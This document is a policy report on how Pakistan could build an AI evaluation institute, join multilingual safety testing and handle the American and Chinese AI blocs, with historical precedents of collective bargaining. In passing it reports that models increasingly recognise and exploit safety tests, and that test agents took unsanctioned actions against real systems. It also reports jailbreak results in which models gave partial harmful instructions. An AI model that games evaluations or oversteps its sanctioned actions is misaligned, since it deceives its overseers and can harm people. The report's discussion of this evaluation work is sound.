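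In late 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain took over as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting the best performance from a model. The French institute added advice that evaluators with few resources should first settle which decision a test will inform, then start with a light version and go deeper only if it finds something.

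CSIS reports that in September 2024 Washington named Kenya as the final initial member of the international network of AI safety institutes, instead of Germany or Italy, two richer countries that had signed the network's founding statement. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku (2026) gives diplomacy much of the credit. Philip Thigo, whom President William Ruto appointed as technology envoy in March 2024, already sat on a UN advisory body on AI, and Kenya had co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Opoku runs an index of African AI governance and writes as an admirer of Kenya's approach. Timing may have mattered as much as diplomacy, because Ruto was on a state visit to Washington in the week of the Seoul summit. Either way, Pakistan could appoint a similar envoy for the cost of one senior salary.

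### Where Pakistan stands

*AI initiatives from Pakistan*, in the OECD's policy database, lists no safety institute. It lists the Pakistan Digital Authority, a statutory body set up in 2025 whose duties include AI standards and oversight. The authority would be a natural host for an institute. India announced its own institute in January 2025 but is not in the network either.

Pakistan also has no seat on the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel consists of nominees from the 30 countries invited to Britain's 2023 AI summit, including India and Kenya, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* reports that the 2026 edition found testing before release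 had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

Bilal Mateen, a Pakistani physician and the chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, is one of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (APP, *UN chief announces global scientific panel on AI*). The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Mateen does not represent Pakistan, but Pakistani officials could invite him to explain the panel's published findings. The panel presented its first findings in Geneva in July, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (IISD, 2026).

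### What the joint tests found outside English

The network has published three joint tests.

| Date | Models tested | Languages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | Learning to run the same test in several institutes |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Checking whether safeguards hold outside English |
| July 2025 | Two as general agents, two in cybersecurity tasks | 9 in the general strand | Learning to test agents |

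The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test, mainly to learn how to work together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that models at the time had probably already mastered some of the benchmarks.

The second test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), is the most informative about languages. The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them on both models. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers judged the same answers independently. Where the two disagreed, the human verdict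 counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages. They did worst on jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, models would begin with a warning and then give partial instructions anyway.

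The judge model often missed this. Its judgments differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. If every disagreement in Japanese were a harmful answer that the judge had passed, a score of 85% from the judge alone would mean a true score of about 66%. That is the worst case, but it shows why developers need people who speak a language to check their safeguards in it.

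Agents did much worse. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks that tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist in fraud. In English they behaved safely about 40% of the time. In their best languages, one model reached about 57% and the other about 35%. The two judge models' ratings differed from human ratings in 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were too lenient. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

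These results are indicative at best. The second test used one run per language and few annotators, and its models are far weaker than those now on sale. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test, so the network has no comparable published figures for current frontier models. The developers still treat the problem as open. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, says that safety training can weaken in languages with little training data, and when users mix languages or write one in another's script. Millions of Pakistanis do both when they type Urdu in Latin letters and mix in English words.

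### Is Urdu a real contribution?

None of the three tests included Urdu, Pashto or Sindhi, but the network could test them without Pakistan. Canada supplied the testers for Cantonese and Farsi, and the agent test covered Hindi and Telugu without any Indian institution taking part. Britain has many Urdu speakers, and India has tens of millions. Pakistan would be harder to replace for Sindhi and Balochi.

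Its stronger claim is local knowledge. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs of immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test misuse no longer made sense. A tester in London might translate a scam text into perfect Urdu without knowing that scammers in Pakistan imitate the 8171 number that the government uses for cash payments. Kenya contributed this kind of knowledge in the third test, where its staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

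The work is also cheap, at less than $4,000 if labour costs $6 an hour. Translating 699 prompts into three languages would take 175 hours at five minutes per translation. Having two people spend three minutes each on every answer from two models would add about 420 hours. If the true score is near 85%, chance alone could shift the result on 699 prompts by about 2.6 percentage points either way. In a category of only 100 prompts the margin is 7 points, so small differences between categories could be due to chance.

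Pakistan can begin testing without being a member. Singapore put the prompts and scoring methods into Moonshot, a free testing toolkit, and a university in Karachi could use it to run the Urdu version this winter.

### An institute of 20 people

The budget below uses the pay scales and chip rents from earlier estimates.

| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Director | $150,000 |
| Three senior specialists (cyber defence, statistics, agents) | $270,000 |
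| Eight test engineers | $320,000 |
| Five language specialists | $100,000 |
| Three analysts to write advice for ministers | $120,000 |
| Insurance and pensions | $144,000 |
| 10,000 hours of part-time annotation | $60,000 |
| 16 rented accelerators | $280,000 |
| Use of frontier models | $180,000 |
| Travel, offices and isolated machines | $180,000 |
| Total | $1,804,000 |

If the eight engineers and the accelerators came from the core team of 100, the additional cost would be about $1.2 million. Cutting three engineers and two analysts would reduce the staff from 20 to 15 but save only $230,000. Adding five language specialists instead would increase the staff to 25 and cost another $115,000.

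The amount budgeted for frontier models is based on the network's own method. In the cybersecurity strand, each agent made ten attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If 2.2 million of those were input and 300,000 output, one attempt would cost about $30 at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices. A hundred tasks, at ten attempts each, would cost about $30,000 per model, and the budget covers six such rounds.

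The isolated machines are essential. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 Britain's institute disclosed 19 cases in ten test runs where agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A similar incident at a new institute could do diplomatic damage, particularly if the affected system belonged to India.

Most of this work needs only ordinary paid access to released models, plus open-weight models on Pakistani servers. The institute should get written permission from each developer first, because testers who try to provoke harmful answers can lose their accounts or face legal threats. Unreleased models are much harder to get, but the institute could realistically ask its British or American counterpart to run Pakistani tasks on them and send back the scores.

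In its first year, the institute could produce:

- results in Urdu, Pashto and Sindhi for three current models, within three months
- 100 new fraud tasks for agents, half of them in Urdu written in Latin letters
- a test of one AI system before a federal department buys it
- a two-page note every quarter to the prime minister and finance minister on how fast capabilities are changing
- an application to the network, with these results attached

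### Knowing how fast capabilities are moving

The quarterly note would probably be more useful to the government than everything else on the list. Export figures show trouble late, and the companies that publish benchmark scores are selling the models. The institute could collect 600 finished jobs of the kind Pakistani freelancers sell, such as repairing an online shop or writing product descriptions, keep them private, and have each new model attempt the same jobs. Experienced clients would judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work. If the share of the models' work that they judged acceptable rose from 30% to 50% in six months, the finance ministry could prepare emergency payments before the freelancers lost their income.

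Detecting acceleration takes more jobs than detecting progress. Suppose that models complete 40% of the jobs in January, 50% in July and 70% the following January. The half-yearly gain has doubled, from 10 points to 20. The change in pace is *p*₃ − 2*p*₂ + *p*₁, or 10 points. If each result has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of jobs, the standard error of the change is √6 times as large. With 200 jobs, the margin of error is about 17 points, which would hide the acceleration. With 600, it is just under 10. Reusing the same jobs should reduce the error further, since a job that is hard in January is usually still hard in July.

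The institute would still see only what companies had released or shared. METR found its evidence of a speed-up in Anthropic's internal data, which no Pakistani body is likely to get access to. Partners in the network might pass on a general warning, but their agreements with developers would probably stop them from giving details.

### What membership of CERN bought

Pakistan already pays to be an associate member of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which it joined on 31 July 2015. The fee is roughly 1.5 million Swiss francs a year, about a tenth of what a full member of its size would owe and close to the cost of the proposed institute. In return, Pakistanis can apply for fixed-term staff posts and training places, Pakistani firms can bid for contracts, and the government can attend open meetings of the governing council but cannot vote.

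Pakistan had been useful to CERN for two decades before its government had a seat there. Under a cooperation agreement signed in 1994, Pakistani workshops made steel supports for one of the large detectors, and physicists in Islamabad assembled and tested several hundred of its particle-sensing chambers. This work had already given the physicists a place in the collaboration, access to its data and their names on its papers. Non-frontier states would do well to follow the same order in AI and send the network of AI safety institutes useful test results before asking to join.

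A country that joins CERN gets some use of its accelerator, but paying a fee to join the network would not give it access to a frontier model, because the network doesn't own one. Members that lack resources might even receive money, since IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes joint funding to help them.

### Taking part without control

Kenya's experience partly supports the suspicion that poorer members are there mainly for show. Adan and colleagues coded every institute's role in all three tests. Kenya moved from labelling answers in the second test to designing tasks in the third, and its staff co-authored both reports. But the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model itself. The leading institutes ran its tasks and supplied the scoring method. There is no record of Canada running models either, so poverty can't be the whole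 explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may leave out some of what they did.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed a test but depended on others for computing or model access were at most partly independent. The two that controlled both, a Ugandan speech project and a South African study of sentiment in social media, needed only modest resources. The Ugandan team's main experiment took about 20 hours of accelerator time. Pakistan can afford to evaluate released models with the same independence.

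If Pakistan joins the network, it should ask to lead one group of tasks, including the scoring, and to run the models on its own account. It should also get written permission to reuse the data and publish separately. If the members refuse all of this, Pakistan would do better to publish alone, which would also save money on travel.

The shortage of staff is harder to solve. Twenty people would be a fifth of the core team, and every working group takes up some of their time. Under the French institute's advice, a test that won't change any decision in Islamabad should wait, however much the other members want it.

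### Leicht's criticism and the rules middle powers have written

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that middle powers overestimate what regulation can do for them. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would struggle politically to enforce it against frontier developers, while international agreements can't bind an American government that sees AI as a strategic necessity. He thinks these states should focus on how people use AI within their borders.

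Schwab and colleagues found little binding law to defend. They searched legal texts and official guidance in twenty jurisdictions, including India and Kenya but not Pakistan, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI that covered assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, or reporting serious incidents. They recorded confirmed gaps as well as rules, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

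Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and at most two of those, in the EU and South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions had an evaluation body, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Kenya has drafted demanding duties for developers but has enacted none of them.

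The survey counts what documents require, so it can't show whether anyone complies. An expert from Japan told the team that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as an order. The survey's categories also come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look better. Even so, the counts support Leicht's view that middle powers have little leverage over developers. They don't prove that binding rules would fail, because hardly anyone has tried them.

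Pakistan has less leverage over AI developers than most of the twenty, so it should follow Leicht's advice and leave regulating them to others. An institute would still be useful, because a government can set conditions on what it buys. Japan's rules for public purchases of generative AI require checks before a system is used and after a major update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the banks it supervises to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Under federal contracts, Pakistan's finance ministry could similarly refuse to pay for an updated model in a hospital or tax office until the institute has tested it in Urdu.

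## Dealing with the American and Chinese AI blocs

Nearly all suppliers of advanced AI models and chips are American or Chinese, and the American and Chinese governments now each lead a group of states that cooperate on AI. Pakistan helped found the Chinese-led group in July 2026, and India belongs to the American-led one. The groups' founding documents place few obligations on members, but in August Reuters reported that American officials were preparing to make countries choose between the two.

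### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from mines and chip factories to data centres. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and has no budget, deadlines, penalties, or rules for joining or leaving. Its signatories promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also hope to cooperate on screening investment, protecting sensitive technology and building trusted networks. The declaration doesn't stop them from joining other organisations.

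Sources differ on how many members Pax Silica has. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gives 25 signatories in October 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

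On 25 June 2026, a wider group of 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It supports light regulation, joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and wider access to computing power. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Pax Silica members can share in investment opportunities, while countries that sign only the statement have made a symbolic commitment.

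When the 35 signed, the American order from June still barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, even citizens of Pax Silica members such as Britain and Japan. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the group, defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

Ten members went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

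Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the State Department announced plans in March to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. The publication could not establish from public records how much the department had spent. Split equally among 25 signatories, the full sum would give each $10 million, enough for about 180 accelerators. The State Department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to the fund.

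Membership can also provoke opposition at home. Tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more formal on paper. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its founders, which include China, Russia, Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, signed the agreement on 16 July. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

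Xinhua's account mentions no budget, membership fee or ratifications. The Pakistan Institute of Development Economics describes WAICO's governance, standards and programmes as still evolving. For now, Pakistan's ministries should assume that membership brings meetings and contacts but no money.

Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar signed the WAICO agreement for Pakistan. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan signs WAICO agreement in China* (2026) says that the government wants to help bridge the global AI divide and promote equitable access. The Express Tribune's *Pak, China forge AI partnership* (2026) instead presented the signing in its headline as a closer tie to China, and officials in Washington may well have read it the same way.

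China's practical offer is its open-weight models. Anyone can already download the best ones without going through the organisation, though Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to future models.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft said that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It didn't name China. An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". The letter would add a duty that the Pax Silica Declaration does not contain.

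Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both blocs. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists what the country wanted from the American side, including investment, data centres and domestic factories to process minerals it would otherwise export raw.

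Kazakhstan depends heavily on American chips. RUSI reports that both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and that the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. An American developer, Firebird, plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 accelerators, and the AI minister hopes to open 186 MW of capacity in 2027, enough for about 93,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts per chip. Kazakhstan has also worked with the Chinese company 01.AI, a partner in the Kazakh language model AlemLLM.

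The State Department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026). Alekeyev's wording closely follows the August report, so he may have had no newer information, but nobody appears to have reported the letter's delivery since.

Kazakhstan has stayed in both groups and kept working with both countries. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days after the Reuters story, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. On 2 October, Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement for a Kazakh data centre. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did Sweden, Norway or the Philippines, so its absence is weak evidence that it was punished.

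The leak may have had some effect anyway. In October, RUSI still found only one country in both groups. The draft may have deterred others, or few may have wanted to join both in the first place.

### Joining one side

Chatham House lists alignment with one power as an option for middle powers, and Anton Leicht prefers that they join the American supply chain. A country that makes something American AI companies need gives the United States a reason to keep supplying it. The country also gets access to the strongest models and chips, at least in normal times.

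South Korea can follow this advice because it makes memory chips. Pakistan has much less to offer. Its best candidate is Reko Diq, a large copper and gold deposit in Balochistan, but the mine is not due to produce anything before 2028, and a takeoff could be over by then.

Pakistan's experience of aligning with the United States is also discouraging. It worked with the United States in the Afghan war of the 1980s and ordered American F-16 fighters during those years. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and an American law then stopped the deliveries. Pakistan had paid about $658 million for 28 aircraft that it never received. It recovered the money, partly in wheat, under a December 1998 settlement.

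Pakistan's nuclear programme was the legal reason, but American officials had known about it for years and tolerated it while they needed Pakistan's help. A takeoff could change American needs much faster than the end of the Afghan war did. If AI companies came to need fewer foreign workers or found substitutes for a partner's minerals, that partner would lose its value within a few years of joining.

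Joining only the Chinese bloc has a different weakness, which is that Pakistan would have too few chips to run its models. Chinese open-weight models are good and cheap, and a copy on a Pakistani server keeps working if relations with China worsen. But China is itself short of advanced chips, and most of Pakistan's accelerators come from Nvidia.

### Dealing with both sides

In August, Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, argued for hedging. American companies have the best chips and models, he said, while Chinese open models are much cheaper, "and we would like to have access to both". Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement but does not belong to Pax Silica.

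Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026), a Pakistani opinion article, argues that choosing a side would be especially expensive for developing countries because their systems mix Chinese infrastructure with American chips and cloud services. It also argues that the United States would struggle to enforce a ban on Chinese AI. American officials could find and count Huawei telephone masts, but copies of a model can spread through universities and firms without crossing a border. This second argument is weaker for large deployments, because their chips sit in a few known buildings and need American licences.

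The United States treats hedging unevenly, as its responses to Turkey and India buying Russia's S-400 air-defence system show. Turkey, a NATO ally, took delivery in July 2019. The United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme that month, although Turkey had put in about $1.4 billion and its firms made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. India began receiving its S-400s in late 2021 and has faced no American sanctions for buying them. The military risks differed, since Turkey would have flown F-35s near the Russian radars. But American officials also wanted India as a counterweight to China and were willing to make an exception for it.

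Washington may be similarly patient with Kazakhstan because of its minerals, but Pakistan can't count on the same treatment. The article in Geo News points out that a threat to expel mineral-rich countries would affect the partners Washington least wants to lose.

### Threatening to switch

Forethought, a research group that hopes the gains from AI will spread abroad, suggests that countries could bargain for a share of them by threatening to move to the other bloc. How well this works depends on what each party can fall back on if there is no agreement.

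A standard rule from bargaining theory, due to the mathematician John Nash, gives each party its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If a deal is worth *V* in total, the country's fallback is worth *f* and the United States' is worth *g*, the country gets

*f* + (*V* − *f* − *g*)/2 = (*V* + *f* − *g*)/2.

A country therefore gains 50 cents for every extra dollar its own fallback is worth, and another 50 cents for every dollar the United States would lose if the talks failed.

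The table applies this to two invented deals. In each, a country gets access to American chips and models in return for cutting technology ties with China. The exporter makes machines that chip factories need.

| Value per year | Chip-equipment exporter | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the deal | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Country's share if both fallbacks are zero | $5 billion | $100 million |
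| Country's gain from switching to China | $6 billion | $50 million |
| American loss if it switches | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Country's share if it can credibly threaten to switch | $9 billion | $130 million |

The exporter adds $4 billion to its share, while Pakistan adds $30 million, only $5 million of which comes from American fear of losing the country.

Even this result overstates Pakistan's leverage, because the rule gives some weight to a threat that the country would be foolish to carry out. Under a stricter rule that many economists prefer, a fallback affects the deal only if it is worth more than what the country would have received without it. The exporter would still get $6 billion, because China's offer is worth more than the exporter's $5 billion share. Pakistan would stay at $100 million, because nobody would believe it would give that up for $50 million.

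Pakistan would also lose business by switching. The United States is the largest market for its software exports, and American clients might drop suppliers from a country that openly sided with China. Losing more than about 1% of last year's $4.6 billion in IT exports would outweigh the $50 million gain.

If Pakistan can keep its Chinese ties and still sign the American deal, it gets $100 million from one and $50 million from the other, which is more than it could win with even the best threat. The draft letter matters because a rule against belonging to both sides would cost Pakistan up to $50 million a year in this example. Pakistan should therefore not leave WAICO for an American promise worth less than that.

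The threat is risky even for the exporter. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and its government has objected to proposed American laws that would further restrict sales to China. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate.

### Pakistan's position between them

China is Pakistan's largest bilateral lender and supplied about 81% of its arms imports between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2025, China had roughly $4 billion on deposit at the State Bank of Pakistan. If it withdrew that sum now, Pakistan's reserves would cover 2.5 months of imports instead of 3.1. According to PIDE, the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor (CPEC), a Chinese-financed building programme, already has channels for cooperation on data centres, cloud computing, cybersecurity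 and AI.

The United States buys more of Pakistan's exports than any other country and has the largest share of IMF votes, about 16.5%. In December 2025 its Export-Import Bank approved $1.25 billion in finance connected with Reko Diq. Pakistan's planning minister visited California and Texas in the month Dar signed the WAICO agreement. The government also signed a letter of intent with Plug and Play, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, to support up to 300 university start-ups and introduce Pakistani founders to more than 600 corporate partners.

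Pakistan is therefore already hedging. The state's own AI service plans to run the Chinese model Kimi K2 on American Nvidia accelerators. This arrangement is worth protecting, which Pakistan can do by keeping Chinese companies' computing on separate machines and leaving licensed American chips out of WAICO projects.

India's membership makes Pax Silica less attractive to Pakistan than it was to Kazakhstan. The declaration gives no member a formal veto over newcomers, but India belongs to a group of ten that is now discussing technology security. India could argue that Pakistan would pass American technology to China. Pakistan would gain little by asking to join and might be publicly refused. It could first try to sign the AI Opportunity Statement, which is vaguer and has more signatories.

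PIDE advises Pakistan to start with three kinds of WAICO work: demonstrations of AI for development, multilingual models that run on modest hardware, and joint training and research. It suggests running the first pilots through existing CPEC channels, in fields such as predictive maintenance for factories, logistics and crop advice. Foreign partners would supply models, computing power and finance, and Pakistanis would contribute data, testing and local engineering. PIDE also says Pakistan's role as a bridge should not tie it exclusively to one side.

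This is mostly good advice, and small pilots would quickly show whether WAICO can deliver anything. A useful first request would be a year's use of 100 accelerators, which would cost about $1.75 million to rent. If WAICO could not arrange that for a founding member by the end of 2027, Pakistan should send fewer officials to its meetings.

PIDE also proposes a WAICO coordination mechanism to align emigrant experts, start-up support and technology networks with national priorities. This is risky, because a Pakistani engineer at an American AI company could get into serious trouble if her advice to Islamabad passed through a body linked to Shanghai. A separate office with no WAICO staff should handle the American contacts.

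### If the chosen side falls behind or closes its doors

A rapid takeoff would give non-frontier states more to gain or lose from each strategy. The capability gap between the United States and China might widen, and either government might decide that its best models were too dangerous or too valuable to share.

| Strategy | If that side falls behind | If that side closes its doors |
|---|---|---|
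| Align with the United States | Pakistan has to rebuild its Chinese ties from a weak position | Exporters lose up to $920 million a year, with only stored models to fall back on |
| Align with China | Exporters compete with weaker tools than their rivals use | Downloaded models keep working but age, and American chips may be unavailable |
| Deal with both | Work moves to the stronger side | Work moves to the side that is still open |
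| Threaten to switch | The threat loses its force if China is the one behind | Pakistan has to carry out the threat or back down |

The $920 million is the earlier estimate for a year without frontier models. A lag that looks tolerable today would become expensive for a country tied to China. If AI progressed four times as fast, a six-month lag would equal two years of progress at the old pace. Pakistani programmers, for example, would be bidding against Indian programmers who had better tools.

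Hedging could make a cut-off more likely if it annoys the supplier. Suppose that a Pakistan aligned with the American bloc has a 20% chance of losing American models in a given year of a takeoff, and has no good substitute. Its expected loss is $184 million. If it hedged, and working Chinese services halved the damage, its expected loss at the same 20% risk would be $92 million. The expected loss would return to $184 million if hedging raised the risk to 40%, so hedging is the better choice unless it more than doubles the chance of a cut-off.

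Nobody knows whether hedging would raise the risk. Kazakhstan's experience so far suggests not, but it covers only a few months, and the Americans never sent their letter in that time. Some American clients may also refuse code written with Chinese models. The substitute would then do less than half the job, and even a small rise in the risk could make hedging a mistake. Pakistan's software association could ask its members' largest clients now whether they would accept such code.

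Hedging would fail completely if the American and Chinese governments both cut off foreign access to their AI technology at once. This is more likely during a takeoff than at any other time because each would be watching the other for signs of a decisive lead. Pakistan would be left with its stored models, whatever chips it owned, and any partners it had found outside both blocs.

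## Bargaining together with other states

Pakistan alone has little bargaining power with American or Chinese AI companies. But about three quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, and poorer states have sometimes acted together to get a technology that richer ones controlled. They succeeded with HIV drugs and partly succeeded with flu vaccines. They failed in the 1970s when they tried to change the rules of the world economy, and in 2021 a joint purchase of Covid-19 vaccines delivered most of its doses late.

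### Indonesia's flu viruses

For decades, national laboratories sent flu viruses free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which worked out which strains were circulating and passed the results to vaccine makers. *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* describes how Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, lost patience with this arrangement. In 2006 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu and found that rich countries with no cases were ahead of her in the queue. An Australian company then developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without asking Indonesia. Supari stopped sending samples around the end of that year.

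She wanted access to vaccines in return for virus samples, and she had a plausible legal case. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, points out that no treaty then in force obliged a country to share samples. Indonesia based its claim to own them on the Convention on Biological Diversity. Fidler thought the convention was a poor fit, because it protects living things that countries want to conserve, and everyone wanted to get rid of H5N1.

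Indonesia also agreed to give the American company Baxter samples in exchange for vaccine technology, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigns on trade. Indonesia promised WHO in February 2007 that it would resume sharing samples, the American Society of International Law reports, but the stand-off continued.

WHO's members opened formal negotiations later that year, and 109 countries took part. In 2008 they dropped seasonal flu from the talks, which left much less to share. The talks ended without agreement in May 2009, a month after a new H1N1 flu started to spread around the world. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 poorer countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

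Governments agreed on a framework in April 2011. Companies that use the network now pay half of its running costs. A vaccine maker that wants samples must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. The first option in the standard contract, WHO's *SMTA 2*, is for the company to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line. Most of the framework's other provisions are worded only as things governments and companies "should" do, and the 2011 paper described the framework as "inherently weak".

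The results look better now. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts, access to about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, and $350 million collected from industry. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the doses would arrive.

### HIV drugs and the Doha Declaration

In 2000, a year of HIV treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000, and only one in a thousand Africans with the virus received it. Patents kept the price high. A 1994 agreement known as TRIPS required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant 20-year patents in every field of technology, including medicine. When South Africa passed a law to make cheaper drugs available, 41 companies sued its government.

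India did not have to grant patents on drugs themselves until 2005, so its firms could legally copy them. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year in early 2001. The patent holders' lowest announced price was about $1,000.

The diplomatic campaign took only seven months. In April 2001, African countries asked the WTO's TRIPS council for a special session, according to South Centre's *Doha Declaration on TRIPS and Health* (2013). Oh's *Developing countries call for action on TRIPS at Doha WTO Ministerial Conference* reports that fifty developing countries joined the call for action when the council met on 20 June. India and Pakistan both signed the group's joint paper.

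On 14 November 2001, WTO ministers adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health". Each country could decide what counted as an emergency and when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets another firm make a patented product in return for a payment to the patent's owner. The poorest countries did not have to enforce drug patents until 2016.

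In *Reframing the issue*, Odell (2009) treats this as a puzzle because the coalition had no obvious power. Part of the answer is that the WTO works by consensus. Rich countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks at Doha, after failing in Seattle two years before, and the coalition could have blocked it. The coalition was also lucky. After somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn, US officials threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic used to treat it, which made it hard for them to tell Africans that patents came before health.

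The price of first-line treatment eventually fell to as little as $67 a year, a drop of more than 99%. Cipla had made its offer nine months before the declaration, but the declaration gave governments legal cover to buy from such firms, and more than 60 developing countries did so on a large scale. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* later found 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which countries used the flexibilities in TRIPS, mostly for HIV drugs. By 2008, generics, mainly from India, made up 95% of donor-funded HIV drugs.

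The savings did not reach every country at once. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* reports that in the year from May 2001, the price of one drug combination fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $3,914 to $3,820 in Mexico. Each government still had to bargain with the patent holders or buy elsewhere, and richer developing countries often came under more pressure not to buy generics.

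### The New International Economic Order

On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. The developing countries, organised as the Group of 77, had a majority there. They demanded control over their natural resources, cartels to raise commodity prices, rules for multinational companies, technology without conditions, better trade terms and debt relief.

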